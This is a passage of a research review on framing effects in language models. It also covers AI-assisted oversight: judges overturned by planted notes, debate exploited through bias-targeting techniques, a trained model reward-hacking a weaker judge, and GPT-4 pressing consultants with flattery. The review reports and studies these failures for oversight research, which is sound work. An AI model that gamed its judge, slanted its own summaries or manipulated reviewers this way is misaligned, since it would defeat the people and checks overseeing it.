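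Lim and colleagues also propose a remedy called DeFrame. The model answers, rewrites the question in the opposite wording, drafts a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. On the questions with too little information, this reduced the difference between wordings by 92% on average. Overall bias fell by 93%, so the difference probably shrank partly because there was little bias left to vary. Unlike the sentence that gives both probabilities, DeFrame keeps the user's original wording, so the design of the test doesn't guarantee its success. It takes four model calls per question.

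### If more capable models respond less to wording

More capable models usually know more, so if they were also less affected by switching between equivalent wordings in general, that would count against the second half of the original hypothesis, which predicts that framing effects grow with knowledge. The weaker version could still be true, because none of these experiments also measured the effect of argument.

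The evidence for a general decline in framing effects is weak. It is strongest for problems with a right answer, where the likely cause is skill at calculation. A model that gets better at arithmetic may give treatment advice that depends less on the wording, even if it has learned no medicine. Larger models gave mixed results on the questions about stereotypes, and GPT-5 was no more consistent than a cheaper model when giving advice.

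A decline in gain-loss effects would also barely affect the prediction about emphasis frames. A model that has learned to recognize equivalent wordings must still decide how much weight to give free speech or public order at a rally, which it can't work out by arithmetic.

Researchers could isolate the effect of domain knowledge by testing the medical and legal copies of the model described earlier on choices from both fields, with options as evenly matched as those in the disease problem. If the gain and loss wordings moved each copy's log-odds as far on medical choices as on legal ones, domain knowledge would have made no difference. The accountants showed roughly this result on business problems.

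## Slanted questions in law, medicine, finance and politics

Questions from people seeking advice often lean one way, even when the person states no opinion. They rarely include two matched descriptions of the same odds. Some rest on a presupposition, as when someone asks "How do I claim for my wrongful dismissal?" and assumes the dismissal was wrongful. Others contain a loaded term, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". Others put one consideration first, as when a patient describes the monthly hospital visits at length and mentions the relief from pain at the end. Only this last type is purely an emphasis frame. Presuppositions and loaded terms often carry a claim about the facts, and a model that changes its answer may be responding to that claim.

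### Questions that name an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested slanted questions on 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics. Most of the legal cases asked which area of law someone's problem belonged to, and the rest concerned hearsay, a kind of second-hand statement that US courts generally exclude. The financial cases were forum posts to sort by topic, and the medical ones were published case reports with several plausible diagnoses. Specialists in each field set the right answers. The researchers then turned these cases into 54,756 questions, nearly all slanted towards the right answer or a wrong one.

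The slant could enter at three levels. In one legal case, a person asked which office of a national chain to file a small claim against, since the local branch had closed. The right category was "courts", and one of the wrong ones was "consumer".

| Level | How the slant enters | A misleading version, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The question names an answer | Is this a consumer question? |
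| Propositional | A premise serves as the grounds for an answer | Is this a courts question, on the grounds that the user is unhappy about a closed store? |
| Global | A premise comes first, and the question names an answer | Given that the user is unhappy about a closed store, is this a consumer question? |

The premises highlight details of the case, so they are close to emphasis frames. Naming an answer suggests a possible answer without stressing any feature of the case.

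Each of the nine open-weight models answered between 55% and 62% of the neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. The table shows each model's accuracy when the question named an answer (the root level), its accuracy over all multiple-choice versions, and the share of cases on which it got every version right.

| Model | All versions | Right answer named | Wrong answer named | Gap in points | Every version right |
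|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.4% | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.5% | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.4% | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.8% | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 | 31.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 | 4.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 60.3% | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 | 30.4% |
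| Phi-3 3.8B | 54.2% | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 | 13.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 59.7% | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 | 35.2% |

In every family, the named answer had less effect on the larger model. A model that agreed with whatever the question named would score 100% in one column and 0% in the other, so the fall from 84.4% to 67.3% between the two Llama models does not necessarily mean a loss of skill.

This would count against the second half of the hypothesis if model size were a good measure of knowledge. But the nine models' accuracy on neutral questions varied by only 7 points, which can't easily explain gaps that run from 6 to 60. Accuracy over all versions is no better a measure of knowledge, because most of the slanted questions leaned towards wrong answers and a model could raise its score just by resisting the slant. Larger models may also be more confident in their answers, and Kim and colleagues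 did not record the probabilities needed to distinguish this from a weaker push by the slanted wording.

When a question only names an answer, it also gives a model little to check using its domain knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, and naming an answer may have a similar effect here.

The premises are a better test of emphasis. The root and global versions name the same wrong answer, but only the global version adds a misleading premise. Adding the premise made eight of the nine models more accurate, by 1 to 8 points, while the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, lost 2 points. The hypothesis predicts that emphasis hurts bigger models more, but a single difference of that size is very weak evidence.

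At the propositional level, a misleading premise did not seem to reduce accuracy. Models answered 67–85% of those questions correctly, a higher share than for the neutral ones. This is probably because the published templates for this level name the right category even when the premise suggests another, which gives away the answer.

The yes-or-no results look worse. No model answered every version of even one case correctly. This is a strict standard, because each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get every version right in only 4% of cases. But average accuracy was also low, at 52–61%, and answering "yes" to everything would score 50%. Half of the versions were negated, as in "This is not a courts question, correct?", and a one-word reply to such a question is easy to misread. The models also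 had to answer without reasoning first.

The published results combine law, finance and medicine, so they don't show whether a model is steadier in the fields it knows best. Researchers could use the data to check this by comparing each model's accuracy on the neutral questions in each field with the gap between the two slants in that field. This would hold size and training constant, though the fields would still differ in difficulty.

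### Dilemmas retold

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a collection of about 24,000 two-option decisions called FRAGILE. It covers moral dilemmas, patients who need treatment at the same time, US Supreme Court cases, and conflicts between the duties of different roles. Language models rewrote the cases in three ways, with instructions to keep the facts:

- Value-tinted narration retells the case so that one value, such as security or independence, seems central.
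- A temporal slice describes one option in terms of its immediate consequences and the other in terms of its long-term ones.
- Narrative vividness turns one option into a scene, so that "censor the post" becomes hitting the censor button and stopping the post from spreading.

Each rewrite favoured the option the model had originally rejected. The table shows how often three small models changed their decisions, with the rate for an unslanted paraphrase in brackets.

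| Rewrite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

The headline flip rate of 28.6% matches Llama's average over the three rewrites, but Llama also changed about 20% of its decisions after a paraphrase. The important comparison is between these two rates. A conference abstract of the work, *FRAGILE*, reports that the flips consistently followed the frame's intended direction, but this is almost unavoidable when there are two options and the frame always favours the rejected one.

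Vividness had no effect in that comparison. Chun and Elkins similarly found that harrowing stories barely changed decisions made under written rules, and this result extends theirs to cases that no rule settles.

The effect of the temporal slice came largely from medical triage, where Llama changed 78.8% of its decisions (compared with 42.2% after a paraphrase) and Mistral changed 56.0% (compared with 12.5%). In the other three areas, these two models changed their decisions about as often as after a paraphrase, or only slightly more. Only Qwen showed a clear effect elsewhere. But triage depends on how soon a patient needs help, so if one option mentions effects "right now" and the other mentions effects months away, a sensible reader may conclude that the first patient is in more danger.

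Value-tinted narration had the largest and most consistent effect, and of the three it most resembles the emphasis frames in the human studies. But it did not always preserve the facts. In one dilemma, the choice is whether to sacrifice a child to stop a disaster that "might" end civilisation. In the rewrite, the disaster is "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice is the "singular, guaranteed path" to safety. Hwang and colleagues present this rewrite as an example that earned full marks for quality, including for preserving the facts. The original does say that the information is certain, but the rewrite still strengthens the case for the sacrifice. Changes like this probably explain some of the 15 to 26 point difference between the value-tinted versions and the paraphrases.

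Hwang and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 70B changed 86% of its decisions, three times the rate of the 8-billion-parameter version. The rate was almost the same for all three rewrites, including vividness, which suggests a fault in the comparison with the original decisions. There is also no paraphrase baseline for this model. If the result were reliable, it would be strong evidence that framing has more effect on models that know more.

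### Political terms and premises

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested loaded terms and slanted premises separately. They asked ten models questions on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics did not apply in all three countries, which left 23 combinations of topic and country. The models answered on a five-point scale or in free text, and three of the models scored the free-text answers on the same scale.

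To test the effect of terms, the researchers asked the same question using each side's term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The average answer moved 0.74 points towards the side that uses the term. Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The rates for free-text answers are less certain, since those for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model did the scoring.

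Changing the terms had the largest effect on questions about Gaza and gun control (1.10 and 1.01 points) and the smallest on immigration (0.28), even though immigration has some of the most familiar loaded terms. The terms are not perfect synonyms, since calling someone "illegal" rather than "undocumented" adds the claim that they have broken the law. Still, the policy question stayed the same, and few people would learn anything new about immigration from the choice of adjective.

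Premises had a larger average effect, 1.14 points, but this effect is harder to interpret. One premise might mention pressure on public services, while its counterpart mentions immigrants' contribution to economic growth. In the multiple-choice version, models rated their agreement with each statement, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side. A model that gives both statements 4 out of 5 therefore scores 4 on one and 2 on the other. This counts as a 2-point shift, although a person can consistently believe that immigration both strains services and helps the economy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that this test doesn't isolate a change in policy stance. The free-text effects were larger for most models, but a reply that discusses the premise in the question may also score as support for it.

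Frames had more effect in one political direction. Across terms and premises, slants towards the side the researchers call "pro" moved answers 0.74 points from those given to a neutral survey question, compared with 0.23 points for slants the other way. Andrews and colleagues found that a frame's effect on farmers depended on their values, and models might likewise respond more to slants that fit their existing leanings. The model study wasn't designed to test this, and it didn't measure what the models knew about each topic.

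### Frames combined with social pressure or argument

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, combined framing with peer disagreement. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, that it had answered yes or no to a question and that a certain share of its ten peers had given the opposite answer. The questions concerned green energy, responsible AI and mandatory vaccination. Each had a moral version, an economic version and a "sociotropic" version about benefits to society as a whole.

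The model's "yes" answers were hardest to overturn when the question was framed morally. Averaged over the three topics, 74% of its peers had to disagree before it switched more than half the time, compared with 71% for the sociotropic version and 63% for the economic one. The economic version did not always make the model easier to persuade, however. On green energy, turning a "no" into a "yes" took slightly more disagreement with the economic version than with the moral one (75.4% versus 74.9%).

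The frames also posed separate questions. A person could answer no to "Is green energy a smart economic policy?" and yes to "Is supporting green energy a morally right choice?" The experiment therefore shows how firmly the model held various opinions, but not how emphasis changes a single opinion. The peers gave no reasons for their views, so the pressure they applied came from their number rather than from argument.

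In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Half saw a statement in favour and half saw its negation, which is close to an equivalency frame. Everyone then read three real arguments, taken from comments on a Reddit debating forum, and gave their views again. Six models simulated each participant, given the participant's actual starting view.

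The wording changed people's initial support on two of the three topics, but had no detectable effect on how much the comments changed it. For basic income, average support fell by 0.43 points on a five-point scale with one wording and 0.36 with the other. Gemini 3 Flash, however, lowered its simulated support by 0.54 points when the statement favoured basic income and by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar difference (0.50 and 0.13). In these simulations, the framing changed how much the models responded to argument, so an experiment that tests framing and argument separately could miss part of the effect.

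The models were predicting other people's views, though, and may respond differently when giving their own advice. The participants also rated their familiarity with each topic, and Pohl and colleagues list familiarity and wording as separate predictors of how far views moved. Testing whether people who were more familiar with a topic responded differently to the wording or the comments would come close to testing the hypothesis on humans, although feeling familiar with a topic is a poor measure of knowing about it.

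### Has the weight changed, or the belief?

According to the theory of emphasis framing in humans, a frame leads people to give a consideration more weight without changing their estimates of the facts. None of these studies shows a model doing this.

Hwang and colleagues came closest to looking inside the models, by translating the internal activity just before each decision into the words it most favoured. After a temporal rewrite, these words included "immediate" and "instantly". This could equally mean that urgency had gained weight, that the model represented the danger as nearer, or that it was echoing the prompt. Value-tinted narration should show a change of weight most clearly, but it produced mostly fragments of words.

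*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure which evidence a prompt leads a model to focus on. Three small models checked each claim against the same candidate sentences, with instructions to look for support, look for refutation or identify the evidence first. The researchers recorded each model's verdict and the sentences it selected. The selections measure attention to evidence more directly than a verdict alone, but the claims were factual. Selecting a sentence about hospital visits would not show how much the visits should count against relief from pain.

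Researchers could estimate the weight itself by changing the facts. They could ask about the painful treatment from earlier sections, first with monthly hospital visits and then with weekly ones. If the extra visits lower the log-odds of "recommend" by 0.5 when the question focuses on relief, and by 1.0 when it focuses on the visits, the second frame has doubled the effect of the visits. The researchers would also ask the model to estimate the chance of success and the burden of each visit under both frames, to check that those estimates had not changed. Finally, they would vary the amount of relief. If the second frame had doubled the effect of relief too, the model would have become more decisive without changing the relative weight of relief and visits. Repeating this with models that have different amounts of medical knowledge would test the second half of the hypothesis as stated in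 the theory.

### Remedies and the cost of consistency

In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, telling the three small models to be objective raised their average flip rates to between 51% and 53%, and asking for reasons first raised them further. These figures probably exaggerate the harm. The rates rose to around 50% even for vividness, which initially had no effect, and two unrelated yes-or-no answers would differ about half the time. The researchers note that such prompts often change the answer to the original question too, so much of the increase may not come from framing.

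Their own remedy, Valign, combines an instruction with a change to the model's internal activity. The instruction tells the model to step back from urgency and vividness and follow its core values. The intervention then changes h, the list of numbers that represents the prompt partway through the network:

h′ = (h + αw) − Σᵢ [(h + αw) · vᵢ] vᵢ

Here w is a direction the researchers extracted by asking the model what values guide its decisions, and α sets how strongly to push along w. The directions v₁ to v₄ are the four along which h changed most when the time frame or vividness changed, and the sum removes any component along them. Valign reduced the average flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen, and from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral.

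Removing a model's sensitivity to urgent language might also make it slower to recognise a real emergency. The triage cases show no sign of this, since accuracy rose by 0.2 to 8.2 points. But a model can become more consistent by settling on the wrong answer. On role conflicts, Valign lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 to 14 points, depending on the rewrite, and Mistral's by 19 points on the value-tinted versions, while Qwen's accuracy improved.

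Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, address this problem more directly. They compared a model's replies to matched requests about opposing political subjects, such as criticising Islam and criticising Christianity. A judge scored whether the tone and scrutiny were even-handed (Sentiment Consistency) and how fully the model helped with each request (Helpfulness Consistency). A model can achieve balance alone by hedging every answer, and helpfulness alone by arguing eagerly for whichever side the user prefers. On prompts that train for balance, the reward is therefore a product:

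reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness

Evasive answers get little reward in training, however balanced they are, and other training prompts reward helpfulness alone. After training on about 500 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% for balance and from 51.6% to 95.1% for helpfulness. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% for balance and 87.6% for helpfulness. Different models judged the answers in training and in the final test, so Qwen's gains were not simply the result of fitting its answers to the judge that scored it.

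This is good evidence that a model can become more even-handed without becoming evasive. It is weaker evidence about framing, because each pair covers two different subjects, not two descriptions of the same one. Treating both sides equally can also be unfair when the evidence favours one of them. The reward for balance is still highest for an answer midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and Phan and colleagues' two scores would not show whether the trained model had become less willing to say which side the evidence favours.

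These tests also don't show whether a remedy preserves sensible responses to emphasis. A patient who keeps mentioning the hospital visits may be caring for a disabled child at home, and may be revealing which burden matters most. Good advice for that patient could differ from good advice for someone who dwells on the pain, even if the medical facts are identical. A model trained to give both patients the same answer would have a lower flip rate but give worse advice.

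## AI-assisted oversight: AI judges and the people who rely on them

AI systems now produce more work than people can check, so other AI systems do much of the checking. In one common arrangement, an AI judge grades the work and a person sees only the verdict. In another, a person decides whether to accept an AI system's answer, often after questioning that system. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people often supervise models this way in everyday use.

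Framing can enter both arrangements through the summary of the work, which the system under review often writes itself. A coding agent can truthfully write that 38 of 40 tests passed or that 2 failed, and it can begin with the new feature or with the security warning. *JANUS* (2026) measures this kind of slant by matching each sentence to its source fact and scoring the wording 1 if it favours an institution's goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal. Softening a bad result counts as favourable even if the sentence is true.

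The system's summary may also give reasons, which bear on the argument half of the hypothesis. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often, on average, when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade had no more effect than ordinary ones, so a mistaken system could mislead a judge as much as one that is trying to. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers after reading an explanation.

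### Judges that can check for themselves

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's summary. The tasks came from five datasets covering web research, file handling, databases, work in a computer terminal and software repairs. Automatic checks determined the correct verdicts.

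Each judge assessed each case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a short note saying that an earlier reviewer had reached the opposite verdict, so whenever the judge had been right, the verdict in the note was wrong. The note overturned some correct verdicts for every judge on every dataset, and up to 40% for the worst combination of judge and dataset. Even a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to barely looking overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had reached their destination, but still failed the work after reading the note.

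This is closer to unsupported argument than to framing, because a reviewer's verdict is normally some evidence about the work. But it is weak evidence compared with inspecting the database directly, so a judge that has just done so should hardly change its mind.

To find out which features of the note influenced the judge, Brown and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts from three of the datasets, with a fixed list of possible faults. They counted how many more faults the judge marked as present when a note came with the case. Telling the judge that a fault was present had a much larger effect than asking it to check for one. The effect also grew with the credibility of the claimed source and with how confidently the note was worded. Naming a source without asserting anything had about as much effect as neutral filler. Some difference between asserting and asking is reasonable, because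 an assertion carries information that a request lacks, but anyone who writes instructions for a judge would do better to ask about a suspected fault than to state it. Dubois and colleagues' results on sycophancy support similar advice for chatbot users.

The two Claude judges were more likely to abandon a correct verdict when they had taken more steps to investigate, though the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23). The two open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to investigate more would not solve the problem. That may be right, but the correlation doesn't show that extra work made the judges easier to sway, because hard cases take more steps and are closer calls.

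Three models then compared each judge's work with and without the note. In 75% of the correct verdicts that Opus 4.7 abandoned, and 67% of those that Sonnet 4.6 abandoned, they concluded that the judge had investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. The exact shares are uncertain because Opus 4.7 was one of the three models and had the deciding vote when they all disagreed. If the pattern is real, a person or a second system could easily check for it by comparing the findings in the judge's working with its verdict, and could look again at any case where the two conflict.

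The study did not measure what the judges knew about databases or software. The two proprietary judges were about as susceptible as the two open-weight ones, so there is no sign that general capability protected them.

### People who check an AI system's answer

People can also investigate an answer thoroughly and end up more confident in a mistake. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. They knew that most of GPT-4's answers were correct (the actual figure was 75%). Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4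 to guide their research.

Participants were right 73% of the time with this guidance and 74% without it. They could have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. On average, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, though their confidence rose more for correct answers. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The guidance may have been too poor to help. Experts reviewed it for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

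Some of this extra confidence is reasonable, since failing to find a problem with an answer from a fairly reliable source is weak evidence that the answer is right. But participants often researched the claims in the answer, and many of those claims could be true even though the conclusion was false. The answer may therefore have worked like an emphasis frame by directing attention to some parts of the question. The experiment can't show how much this mattered, because no group did its research before seeing GPT-4's answer. It also doesn't show whether a surgeon or a lawyer would have been harder to mislead, since the participants were not experts.

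Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people were more often right after shorter conversations with the model. This suggests that many of them gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy can improve accuracy, but it provides little supervision on questions that only the model can answer.

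Questioning the system directly may not help either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics that supported it. If they pressed further, it produced apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the same conclusion. Further challenges drew a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user.

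In the sycophancy tests described earlier, models often gave way when users challenged them. The consultants may have met more resistance because many of them asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its answer, which invites a defence, instead of proposing a different one. GPT-4's replies also mixed argument with framing. A new statistic may be a reason to prefer one brand, but choosing only the statistics that favour it frames the comparison.

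GPT-4 dates from 2023, as the commentator Downes points out, so the study is limited as evidence about current systems. Downes also doubts that the business case had a single correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to defend its recommendation. Counting the tactics in its replies also doesn't show how often they changed a consultant's decision.

An experiment with right and wrong answers gives better evidence that a model's persuasion can do harm. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, had either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to steer quiz takers towards an assigned answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for success, but Claude was more persuasive for both right and wrong answers. It raised quiz takers' accuracy when the assigned answer was right and lowered it when the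 answer was wrong.

### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model chooses between them after hearing both sides, instead of the one side a single system would give. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, so each system will expose the other's errors.

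Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters that year, the gains were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

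Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate in which nothing was hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second model, the critic, examined it and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge gave better verdicts after a debate than after hearing only the proposer, mainly because it was less likely to approve wrong solutions. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rebuttals.

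Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Two pairings did not benefit. In one of them, reviewers examined a sample of correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. When there was a critic, the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing who was right. A judge could benefit without being good at the task itself. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, but it could use an objection that pointed to something it could check.

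The latest experiment with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had encouraging results. It used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead heard from a single adviser, which might argue for either answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started about 10 points lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished about 9 points higher.

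Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The study's title is too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 did benefit, but a debate that clearly helps people may not help an AI judge.

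Debate may be more valuable in training, where a model has many chances to learn what its judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model rewarding solutions it judged correct. Without a critic, rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. But the critic had to be limited to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

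### Whether opposing cases cancel out

Competing frames tend to cancel out among people. This happened when participants who had read different articles about campaign finance discussed the issue together. Debate might protect a judge from framing in the same way, because each side has a reason to stress what the other plays down.

Under the weighted sum of considerations, hearing both sides should fully protect a judge only if the two sides are about equally good at directing attention. In the earlier example of the Klan rally, the free-speech story moved a viewer's attitude from 0 to +1.6. An equally strong story about public order would bring it back to 0, but one that moved the weights back only a quarter as far would leave it at +1.2.

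*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side has an advantage in presentation. AI systems debated which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people each read one debate and gave a verdict. Both sides opened with true facts that suited their case, so every debate contained competing emphasis frames. In most debates, one side also used a style of argument designed to exploit a common bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

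These techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. This figure is half the effect of switching the techniques from one side to the other, which changed the share of participants who chose a given suspect by about 17 points. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using such a technique. They chose that side less often than other participants did (48% compared with 63%).

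The result is a warning about debate, but it doesn't show how large the problem is in general. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the sample favours persuasive examples. Some techniques also changed the content as well as the presentation, since the longer arguments included an extra supporting reason. No debate gave both sides the same advantage, so the experiment doesn't show whether two equally skilful presentations would cancel out.

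People were also more accurate when the side arguing for the true culprit spoke first (63% compared with 41%). But that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues never swapped the order within a story, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

Opposing cases can also fail to cancel out when both sides accept the same framing. In the logic puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that judges who approved a wrong solution had nearly always accepted the proposer's rule and tested it only on the proposer's own examples. Critics who approved wrong solutions usually did the same. The frame here is a way of solving a puzzle rather than an emphasis on one consideration, but a similar failure could occur when two systems review a treatment plan. If the plan frames the decision around pain relief, a critic may dispute how much relief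 the treatment gives and never mention the hospital visits it requires. Elasky and colleagues suggest making the judge explicitly compare the two sides' approaches before it decides, but they have not tested this.

### Checks that rebuttal tests leave out

A rebuttal test starts after the judge has given its verdict, so it can't show whether a different wording would have produced a different verdict. Average accuracy can also hide this sensitivity to wording. *FramingQA* reports that high average accuracy can coexist with almost no robustness to rewording.

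The most direct check is to give the judge the same case in two wordings. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, show how to do this without mistaking random variation for an effect of wording. They gave 25 AI judges 880 items, each with two equivalent versions of the instructions, and ran each version twice:

effect of wording = agreement with itself − agreement between wordings

Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, about three times as large as on the next most affected task. Within one family of models, size did not predict stability. The method can miss the effect of wording on a judge that often disagrees with itself, because that judge has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for a judge whose agreement with itself is below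 90%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that equivalent instructions could change a judge's majority verdict, though it tested only ten questions.

These studies reworded the judge's instructions, but overseers also need to reword the case. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 treatment plans, each described once as having a 90% chance of no complications and once as having a 10% chance of complications. It gives the same verdict on both versions for 840 plans. When it reads one version twice, it gives the same verdict both times for 960. The effect of wording is 96% − 84%, or 12 percentage points. An overseer who saw only one verdict per plan would not know that the verdicts on 160 plans depended on wording or chance.

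The judge should report these disagreements instead of averaging them away, so that a person can look at the 160 plans. That person should see both versions, because the original wording alone may influence them. If the aim is to measure framing effects in human reviewers, different reviewers should read different versions, because someone who has read the first will often recognise the second.

Paired wordings can't reveal a fact that both versions leave out, such as the hospital visits if the system under review never mentions them. A separate system could instead write a neutral restatement from the original records that gives both probabilities, lists the benefits and burdens in a fixed order, and includes any fact the first summary omitted. But a model's restatement might keep some of the original slant. To test for this, researchers could write two summaries of a case with opposite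 slants, have the separate system restate each one, and check whether the judge reaches the same verdict on both restatements.

The second system also needs to make different mistakes from the first, or both could overlook the same omission. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared most of their errors.

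Testing AI judges with rebuttals is still worthwhile, ideally under both wordings. Pohl and colleagues found that the wording of a statement could change how much some models shifted their simulated opinions after reading arguments. A judge might therefore reject a false objection in one version of a case but accept it in the other.

### Emphasis that should count

A judge that never responds to framing may miss things that matter. An earlier reviewer's warning can be right, and a patient who keeps mentioning the hospital visits may have a good reason. Similarly, the sycophancy studies found that training a model to resist users can make it slower to accept corrections.

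Brown and colleagues measured this trade-off with four safeguards for Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often a note that contradicted the judge overturned a correct verdict or corrected a wrong one.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
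| Checking rules drawn from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% |
| A second review of each verdict of failure | 16% | 29% |

The instruction not to defer prevented the most harm, but it also removed more than half of the useful corrections. Brown and colleagues emphasise that useful corrections fell by more percentage points than harmful changes did (18 compared with 13). Harmful changes fell by a larger proportion, though (72% compared with 60%). Only about a third of the useful corrections came from better investigation, so many of the lost ones were probably cases where the judge had deferred to a note that happened to be right.

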